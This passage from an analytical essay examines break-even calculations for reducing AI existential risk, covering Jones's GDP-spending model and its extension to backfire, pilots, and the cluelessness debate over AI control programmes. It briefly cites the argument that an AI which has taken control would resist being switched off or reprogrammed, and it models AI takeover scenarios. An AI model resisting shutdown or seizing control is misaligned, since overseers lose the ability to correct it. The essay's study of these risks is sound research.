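A break-even calculation with a fixed loss needs far fewer draws. The inspection law's efficacy has a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 6.8 percent, so the same formula gives about 46.

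The swings come from the simulation and don't mean that the expected value has no definite sign. Given the inputs, the mean of a model like this is usually a fixed number that can be estimated with enough draws. However, Shiller suspects that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite or undefined. If so, extra draws won't help, and the analyst has to limit the time horizon or the size of the loss and defend that limit.

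### When backfires coincide with higher stakes

Even billions of draws give the wrong answer if the model leaves out an important correlation. The 2023 model drew each input independently. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity settles space quickly, the expected value of reducing existential risk might be massively negative.

The calculation is the same as before, except that the loss now varies with the risk, so each scenario counts in proportion to P × L. Suppose the odds of success to backfire are the default 70 to 30, and a backfire changes the risk by as much as a success does. If the stakes are the same in both cases, the project helps on balance. If the stakes are three times higher where it backfires, the benefit is 0.7 units and the harm is 0.9, so the project does more harm than good.

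Any ratio above 2.33 reverses the sign, and ratios in this field can be far higher. Clatterbuck reports estimates by Arvo Muñoz Morán in which one set of assumptions about growth and future risk makes the future 110 million times more valuable than another set does. A slight tendency for backfires to occur in the more valuable futures could therefore decide the result.

Rethink Priorities didn't claim that this correlation exists. One possible cause is rapid AI progress, which could leave less time to correct mistakes in safety work and also speed up space settlement. But a correlation in the other direction would make the projects look even better. Without a specific reason to expect either correlation, the organisation thought independence might be the best available assumption. An analyst can still calculate how strong a correlation would have to be to reverse the decision, then consider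 whether anything could plausibly cause it.

### Detecting and reducing the problem

The simplest check is to repeat the simulation with new random numbers. If the sign of the average changes, the simulation used too few draws. Even if the sign stays the same, every run might have missed the same rare outcome, so the analyst should also count how many draws show any effect and find out how much of the total comes from the largest one. If removing a single draw changes the sign, the average is unreliable.

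Dividing by a quantity that can be zero can make the sign of a result unstable. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the Rethink Priorities model, reported that this was the only cause of an unstable sign in simulations Grilo had run. A common example is the cost per unit of risk removed, which becomes enormous when the reduction is close to zero and changes sign when the reduction crosses zero. Dividing the average reduction by the average cost avoids this problem.

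For a break-even calculation, the best way to get a steadier estimate from the same number of draws is to record the change in the probability of catastrophe in each draw, instead of simulating whether the catastrophe happens. A reduction from 5 to 4.5 percent then counts in every draw, whereas simulated outcomes would differ in only about one draw in 200.

One commenter suggested splitting the model in two. The analyst would calculate the chances of success and backfire exactly and use all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. Multiplying the two parts gives the right answer if they are independent. If backfires might coincide with higher stakes, the analyst has to estimate the value separately for successes and backfires. The analyst could also draw extreme scenarios more often than they would occur and give each a correspondingly smaller weight in the average.

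Random draws are sometimes unnecessary. Michael Dickens, a contractor who helped build the 2023 model, later wrote code that calculates results directly from the distributions, but found this much harder than simulation when the code had to handle every kind of distribution. Shiller defended simulation as more flexible, since direct methods can stop working when the model changes.

All these techniques reduce random error, but they can't correct a badly chosen distribution. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choice of distribution can matter in the 2026 model. For a donor who cares about people in the far future, a fund for AI safety scores 1.10 × 10^30 when every outcome counts at its full probability. When the best 2.5 percent of outcomes get much less weight, the score falls to −2.71 × 10^31. GiveWell's effects are much easier to predict, and its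 score falls by only about 1 percent.

The positive score for AI safety is therefore a small difference between two huge numbers. The original score would be negative if the best outcomes were worth about 4 percent less. The analyst has to estimate those outcomes without any record of similar cases, so an error of 4 percent would be unusually small.

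## A worked example: national spending on AI risk

Charles Jones's 2025 model calculates what share of GDP a country should spend each year to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones gives enough detail for readers to recompute the results, which makes it a good model for testing a negative efficacy.

### Jones's model

Jones assumes that extinction either happens at the end of a fixed period or never happens. Until then, the country spends a share s of its GDP each year on protection. Let p be the probability of extinction without any spending, T the number of years in the period, and φ the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. Let ξ be the fraction of this removable part that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's risk function is then

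risk = p × [1 − φ(1 − (1 − ξ)^(Ts))]

In the baseline, p is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and this amount removes half of that, so the risk falls from 1 to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money would bring it below 0.5 percent. Efficacy rises with spending but at a falling rate, so the country has to decide how much to spend as well as whether to spend.

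In the baseline, the loss is the value of the lives of people alive today, excluding future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this to about 120 times because the loss lies in the future and a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years left when the risk arrives.

The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar buys just enough safety to make up for the consumption it replaces. With the baseline values of ξ and T, Jones's condition for this is

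1 / (1 − s)² = 6.93 × φ × p × 122 × 0.5^(10s)

The left side is the value of a little more consumption, which rises as people give up more consumption. The right side is the value of the extra safety. The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, and 122 is the value of a life in years of consumption after both reductions. The best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if p is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

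Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in about a third. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

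Every value of φ and ξ in these calculations is zero or positive. The cases in which Jones finds that a country should spend nothing combine a low risk with ineffective spending, and none of them involves harmful spending.

### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The 15.8 percent figure fails a simple test even before harm is added to the model. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost 1.58 years' GDP, but Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk, which is half the total, would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP.

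The cause is a mismatch of units. The condition above counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of lost consumption. (The 15.8 percent could instead be a one-time payment, but then the money would have to work ten times as fast as Jones assumes.) The same calibration appears in Jones's slides from August 2025, and the Stanford article repeats the resulting average of 8 percent.

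Multiplying the left side of the condition by ten corrects the model. This has the same effect as dividing p by ten, so Jones's results for a 1 percent risk actually apply to a 10 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero. At 5 percent, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it is 8.3 percent of GDP.

Safety spending may still be a good investment at a 1 percent risk. In one variant, Jones also values a single future generation, which makes the loss three to four times as large. Optimal spending in the corrected model is then about 5 percent of GDP at a 1 percent risk. The assumed efficacy is also low for the first projects a country might fund. In the slides, Jones describes $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, as easy to justify. In the baseline, ten years of that spending would cost $1 trillion and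 remove only about 1 percent of the risk, while a few well-chosen projects might do far better.

The correction changes how high the risk has to be for the spending to break even, but not how backfire affects the answer. The next calculations therefore start from Jones's published figures, with the corrected ones beside them.

### Adding the chance of backfire

Jones's paper doesn't include a case where the spending does harm, so what follows extends it. There is good reason to add one. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out that it is less clear what a country would be buying with this spending than it was in the pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development. Money that speeds up development could raise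 the risk.

Suppose φ is +0.5 with probability 70 percent and −0.5 with probability 30 percent. If the spending works, the risk falls from 1 percent towards 0.5 percent as the country spends more. If it backfires, the risk rises towards 1.5 percent at the same rate. Let r stand for 1 − 0.5^(10s), the fraction of the possible effect that the spending achieves. The expected risk is

0.7 × p(1 − 0.5r) + 0.3 × p(1 + 0.5r) = p(1 − 0.2r)

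Expected risk is linear in φ, so it equals Jones's risk function with φ at its mean, which is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.2. Jones finds that the best spending in that case is 5.9 percent of GDP. The 30 percent chance of backfire therefore cuts the best budget by almost two thirds. At 5.9 percent, the risk falls to 0.83 percent if the spending works and rises to 1.17 percent if it backfires, for an expected risk of 0.93 percent.

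To find the risk that justifies any spending at all, set s to zero in Jones's condition. The left side becomes 1, and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (6.93 × 122 × φ) = 1 / (846φ)

The threshold rises from 0.24 percent when φ is 0.5 to 0.59 percent when the mean of φ is 0.2, which is 2.5 times as high. The general formula for proportional harm gives the same ratio. The next table repeats the calculation for other chances of backfire.

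| Chance of backfire | Mean of φ | Best spending at Jones's baseline (% of GDP a year) | Risk needed for any spending, as published | The same with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 13.4% | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 10.3% | 0.39% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| 35% | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2% | 12% |
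| 50% or more | zero or negative | 0 | none | none |

Spending stops somewhere between 35 and 40 percent. If q is the chance of backfire, the mean of φ is 0.5(1 − 2q). At a risk of 1 percent, the first dollar just pays for itself when

8.46 × 0.5(1 − 2q) = 1

which gives a q of about 38 percent. Jones also offers a shortcut, in which a country should spend nothing if ξ × T × φ × p × 120 is less than 1. Putting in the baseline values and the same mean gives 3(1 − 2q) = 1, so q is one third. The shortcut is stricter because it replaces 6.93 with 5.

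Both limits are below 50 percent because the money has other uses. If the chance of harm is between 38 and 50 percent, the spending would still make extinction less likely on average, but by too little to be worth the cost. When the calculation counts all ten years' cost, the limit is 38 percent at a risk of 10 percent and about 26 percent at a risk of 5 percent.

The highest tolerable chance of backfire also falls if the backfire is larger. If unlimited harmful spending would double the risk, so that φ is −1 when things go wrong, the limit is about 25 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the mean of φ falls to 0.05, and even the first dollar is not worth spending.

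If backfires are more common where AI is more dangerous, the country should use the risk-weighted mean of φ, which would be lower than 0.2.

### Paying for a perfect measure

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* because they ask a different question. They imagine that AI has taken over the economy and made it grow by 30 percent a year, and ask how much people would pay to be sure of surviving to enjoy it. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. Adding a 10 percent chance that an initially safe AI causes extinction 50 years later raises the figure to 93.9 percent. Jones's model leaves out delayed extinction.

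Growiec and Prettner consider these figures conservative because they come from a version of the model in which people never tire of extra consumption. With more realistic preferences, people would give up almost everything to avoid extinction.

But these, like their figure for LeCun's low estimates, are prices for a measure that would remove all the risk. In Jones's terms, φ is 1 and the country can reach the full effect. The spending in Jones's example might remove at most half the risk, and only for ten years.

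The formula also applies to a measure that might backfire. Suppose a measure has a 60 percent chance of removing the whole 10 percent risk and a 40 percent chance of doubling it. On average, it removes a fifth of the risk, and people would give up about 35 percent of their consumption for it, compared with 87.5 percent for a measure certain to remove the risk. At even odds, they would pay nothing. If doubling were more likely than removal, they would need compensation to accept the measure.

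Growiec and Prettner conclude that society's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal" because current spending is close to zero percent of GDP. To show underinvestment, they would also need evidence that extra spending can reduce risk, and evidence of how much that reduction costs.

### Why averaging the best responses goes wrong

An analyst might try to add backfire to Jones's simulation by letting φ fall below zero. This gives the wrong answer, because the simulation finds the best level of spending separately for each draw and then averages the results. In a draw where spending does harm, the best level is zero. With a 30 percent chance of backfire and the other inputs at their baseline values, the average is

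0.7 × 15.8% + 0.3 × 0 = 11.1%

This is nearly twice the correct 5.9 percent. The size of the harm also no longer affects the result. A draw in which spending would double the risk counts the same as one in which it would do nothing, since the best response to both is to keep the money.

The 11.1 percent is the average budget of a country that learns whether the spending helps before choosing how much to spend. That country spends 15.8 percent if the spending helps and nothing if it does harm, so it never spends 11.1 percent. A country that doesn't know whether the spending helps has to choose one budget and bear any harm that results.

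Climate economists have met the same problem because they often average Monte Carlo runs. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, point out that each run draws its inputs at the start and then treats them as known, which resolves all the uncertainty before the first period begins. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) also describe this method's shortcomings and prefer a recursive approach, in which the decision-maker chooses again in each period as information arrives.

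Averaging can err in the other direction when no harm is possible. Suppose p and φ vary independently over Jones's ranges and everything else stays at its baseline value. Expected risk depends only on their means, so the best single budget is still 15.8 percent. The average of the separate answers is only about 12 percent, because many draws call for no spending. Jones's 8.1 percent is therefore not the budget the model would recommend to a country that doesn't know the inputs, even before we correct the units. (Counting the full cost would reduce spending to zero in most of the draws.)

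The next table shows the loss caused by the mistake. It assumes a 10 percent risk and counts the cost for all ten years, which gives the same best budgets as Jones's published baseline. Gains are measured relative to spending nothing, in years of an average person's consumption.

| What the country does | Spending (% of GDP a year) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for backfire | 5.9% | 0.19 years |
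| Averages the separate answers | 11.1% | 0.06 years |
| Ignores backfire | 15.8% | −0.25 years |
| Learns the sign first | 15.8% or nothing | 1.53 years |

Averaging the separate answers loses two thirds of the possible gain. Ignoring the chance of backfire gives a worse result than spending nothing, even though the spending has a 70 percent chance of working and lowers the expected risk.

### What it is worth to learn the sign

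A country that learns whether the spending will help or backfire before choosing how much to spend gains about eight times as much as one that decides without knowing. The difference, 1.34 years of consumption, is the most the country should pay for the information. About three fifths of this value comes from avoiding the harm, and the rest comes from spending 15.8 percent instead of 5.9 percent when the country knows the money will help. If the chance of backfire were only 5 percent, the information would be worth about 0.3 years of consumption.

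A pilot can provide some of this value without being fully reliable. Assume its result is correct four times in five, whether the spending helps or harms. After a good result, the chance that the spending helps rises from 70 to 90 percent, and the best budget is 13.5 percent of GDP. After a bad result, the chance falls to 37 percent, and the best budget is zero. The expected gain with the pilot is 0.89 years, so the pilot is worth about 0.7 years before subtracting its cost, roughly half as much as perfect information.

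A government could start the inspection law with a few developers, watch whether they dropped their own tests, and extend the law only if they didn't. For research, a funder could release money in stages and check after each stage whether the work was advancing AI's general capabilities more than its safety.

Waiting reduces the expected gain surprisingly little in the model. If the country spends nothing for two years, learns for certain whether spending helps or harms, and then has eight years left to act, its expected gain is 1.47 years instead of 1.53. After a five-year wait, the gain is still 1.31 years, though the country would have to spend a quarter of its GDP each year if it learned that spending helps. These results depend heavily on Jones's assumption that the danger arrives all at once at the end of the tenth year. If extinction could come in year three, a five-year trial might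 be useless. The model also assumes that a country can spend a quarter of its GDP as efficiently as a tenth, which is hard to believe because the field needs trained researchers.

Jones cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology such as AI can be best if the damage it might do is irreversible. The same reasoning favours starting small with a protective measure whose harm nobody could undo, such as one that speeds up AI development. The case for starting small is weaker if a government can cancel the measure without lasting damage.

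Some backfires will not show up in any trial. Growiec and Prettner argue that aligning a transformative AI can't be done by trial and error, because an AI that has taken control would not let people switch it off or reprogram it. A pilot can show whether a technique works on today's models or makes developers careless, but not whether it will still work when an AI is able to take over. If the technique could backfire mainly by creating false confidence, a successful pilot might even add to the harm.

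### Is keeping the option open neutral?

Staged spending assumes that whoever runs the programme will respond sensibly to the results. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested developing policies both for centralising control of AI and for spreading it widely, so that governments could choose whichever the situation required. Holden Karnofsky replied that preserving options makes sense for a nonprofit or a company that doesn't know what to do, but that giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention," because nobody knows who will be in power later or how they will use that option.

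To model Karnofsky's objection, suppose that after a perfectly informative pilot the government follows the result with some probability and otherwise spends 15.8 percent whatever the result. With a 30 percent chance of backfire, this lowers the pilot's value, but the pilot is still better than committing to 5.9 percent immediately unless the government would ignore the result more than about three quarters of the time.

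The margin is narrower if creating the option is dangerous. A pilot inspection scheme, for example, needs an agency whose legal powers a later government could abuse. In the example with a 10 percent risk, the pilot's advantage disappears if the possibility of abuse adds about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction. Less harmful abuses would have to be correspondingly more likely to cancel out the advantage.

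Karnofsky also thinks the chance of doing harm approaches 50 percent for most things that affect AI policy. If benefit and harm are equally likely and the same size, a country that has to decide now should spend nothing. If it could first learn whether the spending would help or harm, it would expect to gain 1.1 years of consumption, so this information is most needed in the cases that worry Karnofsky. But an unreliable government also does more damage in those cases. At even odds, the pilot is worse than doing nothing if the government would ignore its result more than about 37 percent of the time.

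## When no probability of backfire can be defended

Some philosophers doubt that any pilot, expert or base rate could reveal whether a measure meant to shape the whole future of humanity helps or backfires. If they are right, an analyst cannot justify choosing a backfire probability of 20 percent over one of 60 percent, and so has no figure for net efficacy to put in the break-even formula. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences.

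### Two kinds of cluelessness

In a 2000 paper, James Lenman used cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument. Some actions affect which people come into existence. Delaying a couple by an hour, for instance, can change which child they conceive, and that child's life and descendants then change countless other things. Many of the most important actions, and a great many trivial ones, have effects like this. Their consequences are vast and impossible to trace, and we can foresee only a tiny part of them.

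A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. An hour's delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might arriving on time, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for what she called simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect particular good effects and particular bad ones, but we don't know how to weigh them.

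Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, gives the example of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation rather than Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of sick children. The malaria charity clearly does more good in the short run, but which charity does more good overall depends on obscure questions about the long-run effects of saving lives. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

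Simple cluelessness doesn't affect a break-even calculation, because effects that average to zero leave net efficacy and p* unchanged. An inspection law will change who meets whom and therefore who is born, but nobody has a reason to think those people will make AI more or less dangerous. The law might also make developers careless or drive them abroad. These are specific reasons to expect harm, and we can't assume they cancel the reasons to expect a benefit just because nobody can weigh one against the other.

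### A range instead of a threshold

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent such beliefs. The analyst keeps every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one. Under the usual decision rule, maximality, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the ranking depends on the distribution, the options are incomparable.

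Incomparable options are different from equal ones. If the inspection law and doing nothing are incomparable, cutting the law's cost by a dollar does not make it the better option, although it would if the two were exactly equal. The law still does much worse than doing nothing under the pessimistic distributions.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies this rule to the priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Mogensen argues that many of these priorities conflict with the rule, because the indirect effects of effective altruists' actions are overwhelmingly important and hard to discern.

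Suppose an analyst can defend only the claim that a measure's net efficacy, m, is between −5 and +10 percent. If the benefit and the harm are each 10 percent of the risk, the chance of backfire is between zero and 75 percent. For the usual example measure, p* is 0.1 percent when m is 10 percent and rises without limit as m approaches zero. Once m falls below 0.01 percent, p* exceeds 100 percent, so no possible risk is high enough for the measure to break even. When m is zero or negative, as it is in a third of the range, there is no threshold.

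Under maximality, the analyst should still reject the measure if p is below 0.1 percent, because it is then worse than doing nothing under every distribution. Above 0.1 percent, maximality gives no verdict, however high p is. With p at 5 percent and a loss of $100 trillion, the measure's expected net value could be anything from −$260 billion to +$490 billion. A higher p widens this range in both directions, so agreeing that AI is very dangerous doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure.

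A range that stays above zero is much easier to work with. If m is between 1 and 10 percent, the analyst should adopt the measure when p is above 1 percent, reject it when p is below 0.1 percent, and leave the question open in between. The analyst therefore needs only a defensible upper limit on the probability of backfire. If p is 5 percent, that limit has to be below 49 percent, so someone who can say only that q is between 10 and 45 percent can still recommend the measure.

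A range like this covers possible values of the average effect, not the spread of results around a known average.

Imprecision also undermines the argument from the LessWrong thread that nearly every measure is worth either doing or preventing. If m could be −5 or +10 percent, adopting the measure is harmful under some distributions and preventing it is harmful under others, so neither is clearly better than doing nothing.

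### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that everyone who tries to do good impartially is in this position. Impartial here means counting everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni developed the argument in a 2025 series of essays and restated it in June 2026. As DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents it, there are three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action follows a sensible rule of thumb.
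2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting this idealized self to rank one action above the other, or to rank them equally. We shouldn't give the actions precise expected values, and we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess either.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

The conclusion is that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies preferring one action to another.

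The third premise rests mainly on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. People know many possible futures only as broad descriptions. DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one in which it leaves 1 percent of the universe to humans. One probability distribution might give the paperclip future a weight of 80 percent and another 20 percent, and the evidence doesn't favour either. Dividing the futures into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable, since the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features considered. Each category would still contain very different futures.

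Other possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni argues that we can't simply extrapolate from the ones we know, because they may be a biased sample. The sample may lean toward reasons for acting if the people who compiled it were eager to act, or toward dangers if they were cautious. Researchers who discover a new way for a measure to backfire should probably change their minds about the ways they haven't discovered, but it is unclear by how much. Any list of backfire routes leaves this uncertainty. People trying to improve the long-run future have also repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of what would help.

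DiGiovanni doesn't extend the argument to everyday decisions. We know enough about sandwiches and have eaten enough of them, for example, to be confident that the next one won't kill us. The argument also doesn't favour inaction, because doing nothing has unknown consequences too and can't be ranked against acting. Other reasons for acting remain, such as honesty and compassion.

A break-even calculation can also have a narrower aim than that of DiGiovanni's impartial altruist. Jones's baseline, for example, counts only the lives of people alive today, so it doesn't require comparing distant futures. It still requires an estimate of net efficacy.

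### A safety programme that changes sign

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. The example has four possible long-run futures. In Rogue, AI systems disempower humanity and permanently impose their values. In Benevolent and Malevolent, relatively good or bad humans do the same. Other covers everything else. The work's net effect is the sum, over all four futures, of the change in each future's probability times that future's value. Because the probabilities must total 100 percent, the four changes must sum to zero.

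DiGiovanni gives each input a range. The programme might change the probability of Rogue by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The value of Rogue lies between 0 and 1, and the value of Benevolent between 0.2 and 2. The two value ranges overlap because even well-meaning humans might be more stubborn in their moral thinking, or less cooperative, than some AI systems. The table shows three pairs of estimates, all within these ranges.

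| What changes | Favourable estimate | Net effect | Unfavourable estimate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Benevolent | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the probability of Rogue | −0.5 points | +0.0005 | +0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where the 0.2 points taken from Rogue go | All to Benevolent | +0.0010 | Mostly to Other | −0.0003 |

In both cases the programme lowers the probability of Rogue by 2 percentage points, as its designers intended, yet the result changes from +0.0058 to −0.0122. Rogue is worth 0.7 here, so when Benevolent is worth only 0.2, the programme replaces a better future with worse ones, and the loss L in the break-even formula changes sign. Better tests of control techniques could not settle the disagreement, because it is about how good the resulting futures would be.

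The change from +0.0005 to −0.0045 concerns efficacy. The programme might make AI companies complacent and so raise the probability of Rogue by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by half a point. The probability of another outcome must then be one point lower, and DiGiovanni takes that point from Other. Since Rogue is worth 0 in this pair and Other is worth 0.5, moving the point lowers the expected value by 0.005, which is the whole difference.

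In the last pair, the programme lowers the probability of Rogue equally in both cases but has different side effects. Most of the probability removed from Rogue might go to Other instead of Benevolent, for instance because the programme affects the race between countries and makes a war with new weapons more likely. In that case, the programme backfires overall, even though it reduces the risk it targets.

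DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and says that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The table shows that ranges this wide can produce either sign, but not that they have to be this wide. An analyst can use the same model to find which figures matter. In the first pair, the programme breaks even when Benevolent is worth 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue. In the second, it breaks even when the programme lowers the probability of Rogue by 0.4 points. Someone who could defend figures above these, with the other estimates fixed, would have a reason to support the programme.

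### The competition of 2026

In June 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to change the debate. The competition drew 76 essays, and the Forum featured some of them from August 17 to 23 (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026).

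The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* on August 29 that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but that their minds had "not been significantly changed". Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which remains open. The judges know the argument unusually well, but they were hardly neutral. DiGiovanni wrote the argument and credits Clifton with some of its key points, and Mogensen had defended a similar view. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence that the replies fail.

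### Can the range be narrowed?

One reply accepts imprecise probabilities but denies that the range includes harm. DiGiovanni quotes a 2021 paper by Greaves and William MacAskill, who think that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for work on AI risk. In their view, this work saves more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000, on every distribution in any reasonable set. If a life is worth $10 million, as US agencies assume, the benefit would then be more than a hundred times the cost on every admissible distribution, and maximality itself would recommend the work.

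DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill understate how often such work could backfire. To defend their minimum, they would have to show that both harmful averages and very small benefits are unreasonable. But Greaves and MacAskill's reply gives a break-even analyst the manageable task of defending a minimum for m. Evidence about a single route can help even if it doesn't produce a best estimate. For instance, finding that inspected companies rarely drop their own tests would rule out some of the most pessimistic distributions for the inspection law.

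Others reject imprecise probabilities and recommend acting on a best guess. Michael Dickens, who helped build Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, defended this view in an essay that the judges shortlisted. He argues that unawareness affects every decision. Even when choosing a sandwich, people can't be sure what they have overlooked, yet they choose well enough. They can also have good reasons that they can't yet explain. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Forecasters predict unprecedented political events better than chance, and Dickens sees predicting the far future as a harder version of the same task. He also considers it reasonable to assume that considerations nobody has thought of cancel out on average.

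DiGiovanni answers that sandwiches and the far future differ only in degree, but that the degree matters. Any reasonable way of filling in the missing details leads to the same decision about lunch, but different ways lead to opposite decisions about the far future. Success at political forecasting is only weak evidence of skill at judging total consequences. Not knowing which way the undiscovered considerations point is different from knowing that they balance. Some critics add that we have to choose something, but DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option.

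*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the whole problem to radical scepticism, such as doubt that the external world exists. If we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see that an action's total consequences are good. We have to weigh them, and there are too many for intuition to be reliable.

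The case for using best guesses is stronger for a break-even calculation than for DiGiovanni's original question. Forecasting whether an inspection law will make an AI catastrophe more likely in the next twenty years is still very hard, but it is much closer to what forecasters do than judging the next billion years.

An analyst who accepts best guesses can use all the methods in the earlier sections. If the best guess is the middle of the range, m is 2.5 percent and p* is 0.4 percent. But if further thought lowered the guess by 2.5 percentage points, there would be no threshold. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* treats complex cluelessness as this kind of fragility, where an estimate could easily change. On this reading, the analyst can act on the estimate but has a strong reason to look for more evidence first.

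### Changing the decision rule

Other replies keep the wide range but reject maximality, which has some strange results. Suppose an agency finds the inspection law incomparable with doing nothing. It could cancel the law, then adopt the same law at a slightly higher cost, because the costlier version is also incomparable with doing nothing. Maximality permits each step, yet the agency ends up paying more for the same law. DiGiovanni responds that this objection assumes each choice should ignore earlier ones, and finds that assumption much less plausible than the first premise of the cluelessness argument.

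In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding objects that maximality gives too much power to outliers. Vinding imagines beings who face a lifetime of torture, and an action whose expected effect ranges, depending on the probability distribution used, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality does not rank the action above doing nothing, because the action does very slightly worse under one distribution. A tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would turn complete indecision into a firm preference.

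Vinding proposes that preference should come in degrees. One simple version compares an action with doing nothing by dividing the midpoint of its range by half the range's width. The result is 1 if the whole range is above zero, −1 if it is all below, and somewhere in between if the range crosses zero. For a net efficacy between −5 and +10 percent, the midpoint is 2.5 percent and half the width is 7.5 percent, so the degree of preference is

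0.025 / 0.075 = 1/3

This is before subtracting the cost. With the usual cost included, the degree of preference depends on p.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Degree of preference for the measure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | −1 |
| 0.2% | −0.33 |
| 0.4% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.33 |

Vinding's index therefore restores a break-even probability of 0.4 percent, the same as for a best guess in the middle of the range. Under the index, the case for the measure never becomes strong, because the degree of preference would be about a third even if catastrophe were certain.

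The judges weren't satisfied. Aldred and Tremlett report that Mogensen was unsure how to understand a preference that comes in degrees, because maximality seems to answer a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought the ends of the range would in practice be too vague to support even a graded verdict. Clifton also objected that a version of the index for comparing two actions can reverse its ranking when the same background consequences are added to both. Vinding replied that such reversals may be less implausible than the results of maximality.

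DiGiovanni's objection is the most serious one for a break-even analyst. Vinding's index favours the measure only because the top of the range is further from zero than the bottom, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to believe this is true of total consequences. In the example, lowering the bottom of the range from −5 to −10 percent reduces the preference, before costs, from a third to zero. An analyst who uses the index doesn't have to rule out every harmful distribution but still has to defend both ends of the range, which are often the hardest figures to estimate.

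Elliott Thornley argues that even someone who accepts imprecise probabilities can rule out many options because they are not the best under any admissible distribution. In the usual example, suppose the full measure costs $10 billion, and a half-sized version has half the effect but costs $7.5 billion. If m could be −5 or +10 percent and p is 5 percent, the half-sized version is incomparable with both the full measure and doing nothing, so maximality permits all three. Yet under every distribution, either the full measure or doing nothing is better than the half-sized version.

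Thornley adds that a coin toss can make the mistake clear. Tossing a coin to choose between the full measure and doing nothing has the same expected effect on the risk as the half-sized version, but an expected cost of only $5 billion, so it is better by $2.5 billion whatever the value of m. Some preferences are therefore justified even under DiGiovanni's standard. (Combining several measures can achieve something similar without a coin, as a later section explains.)

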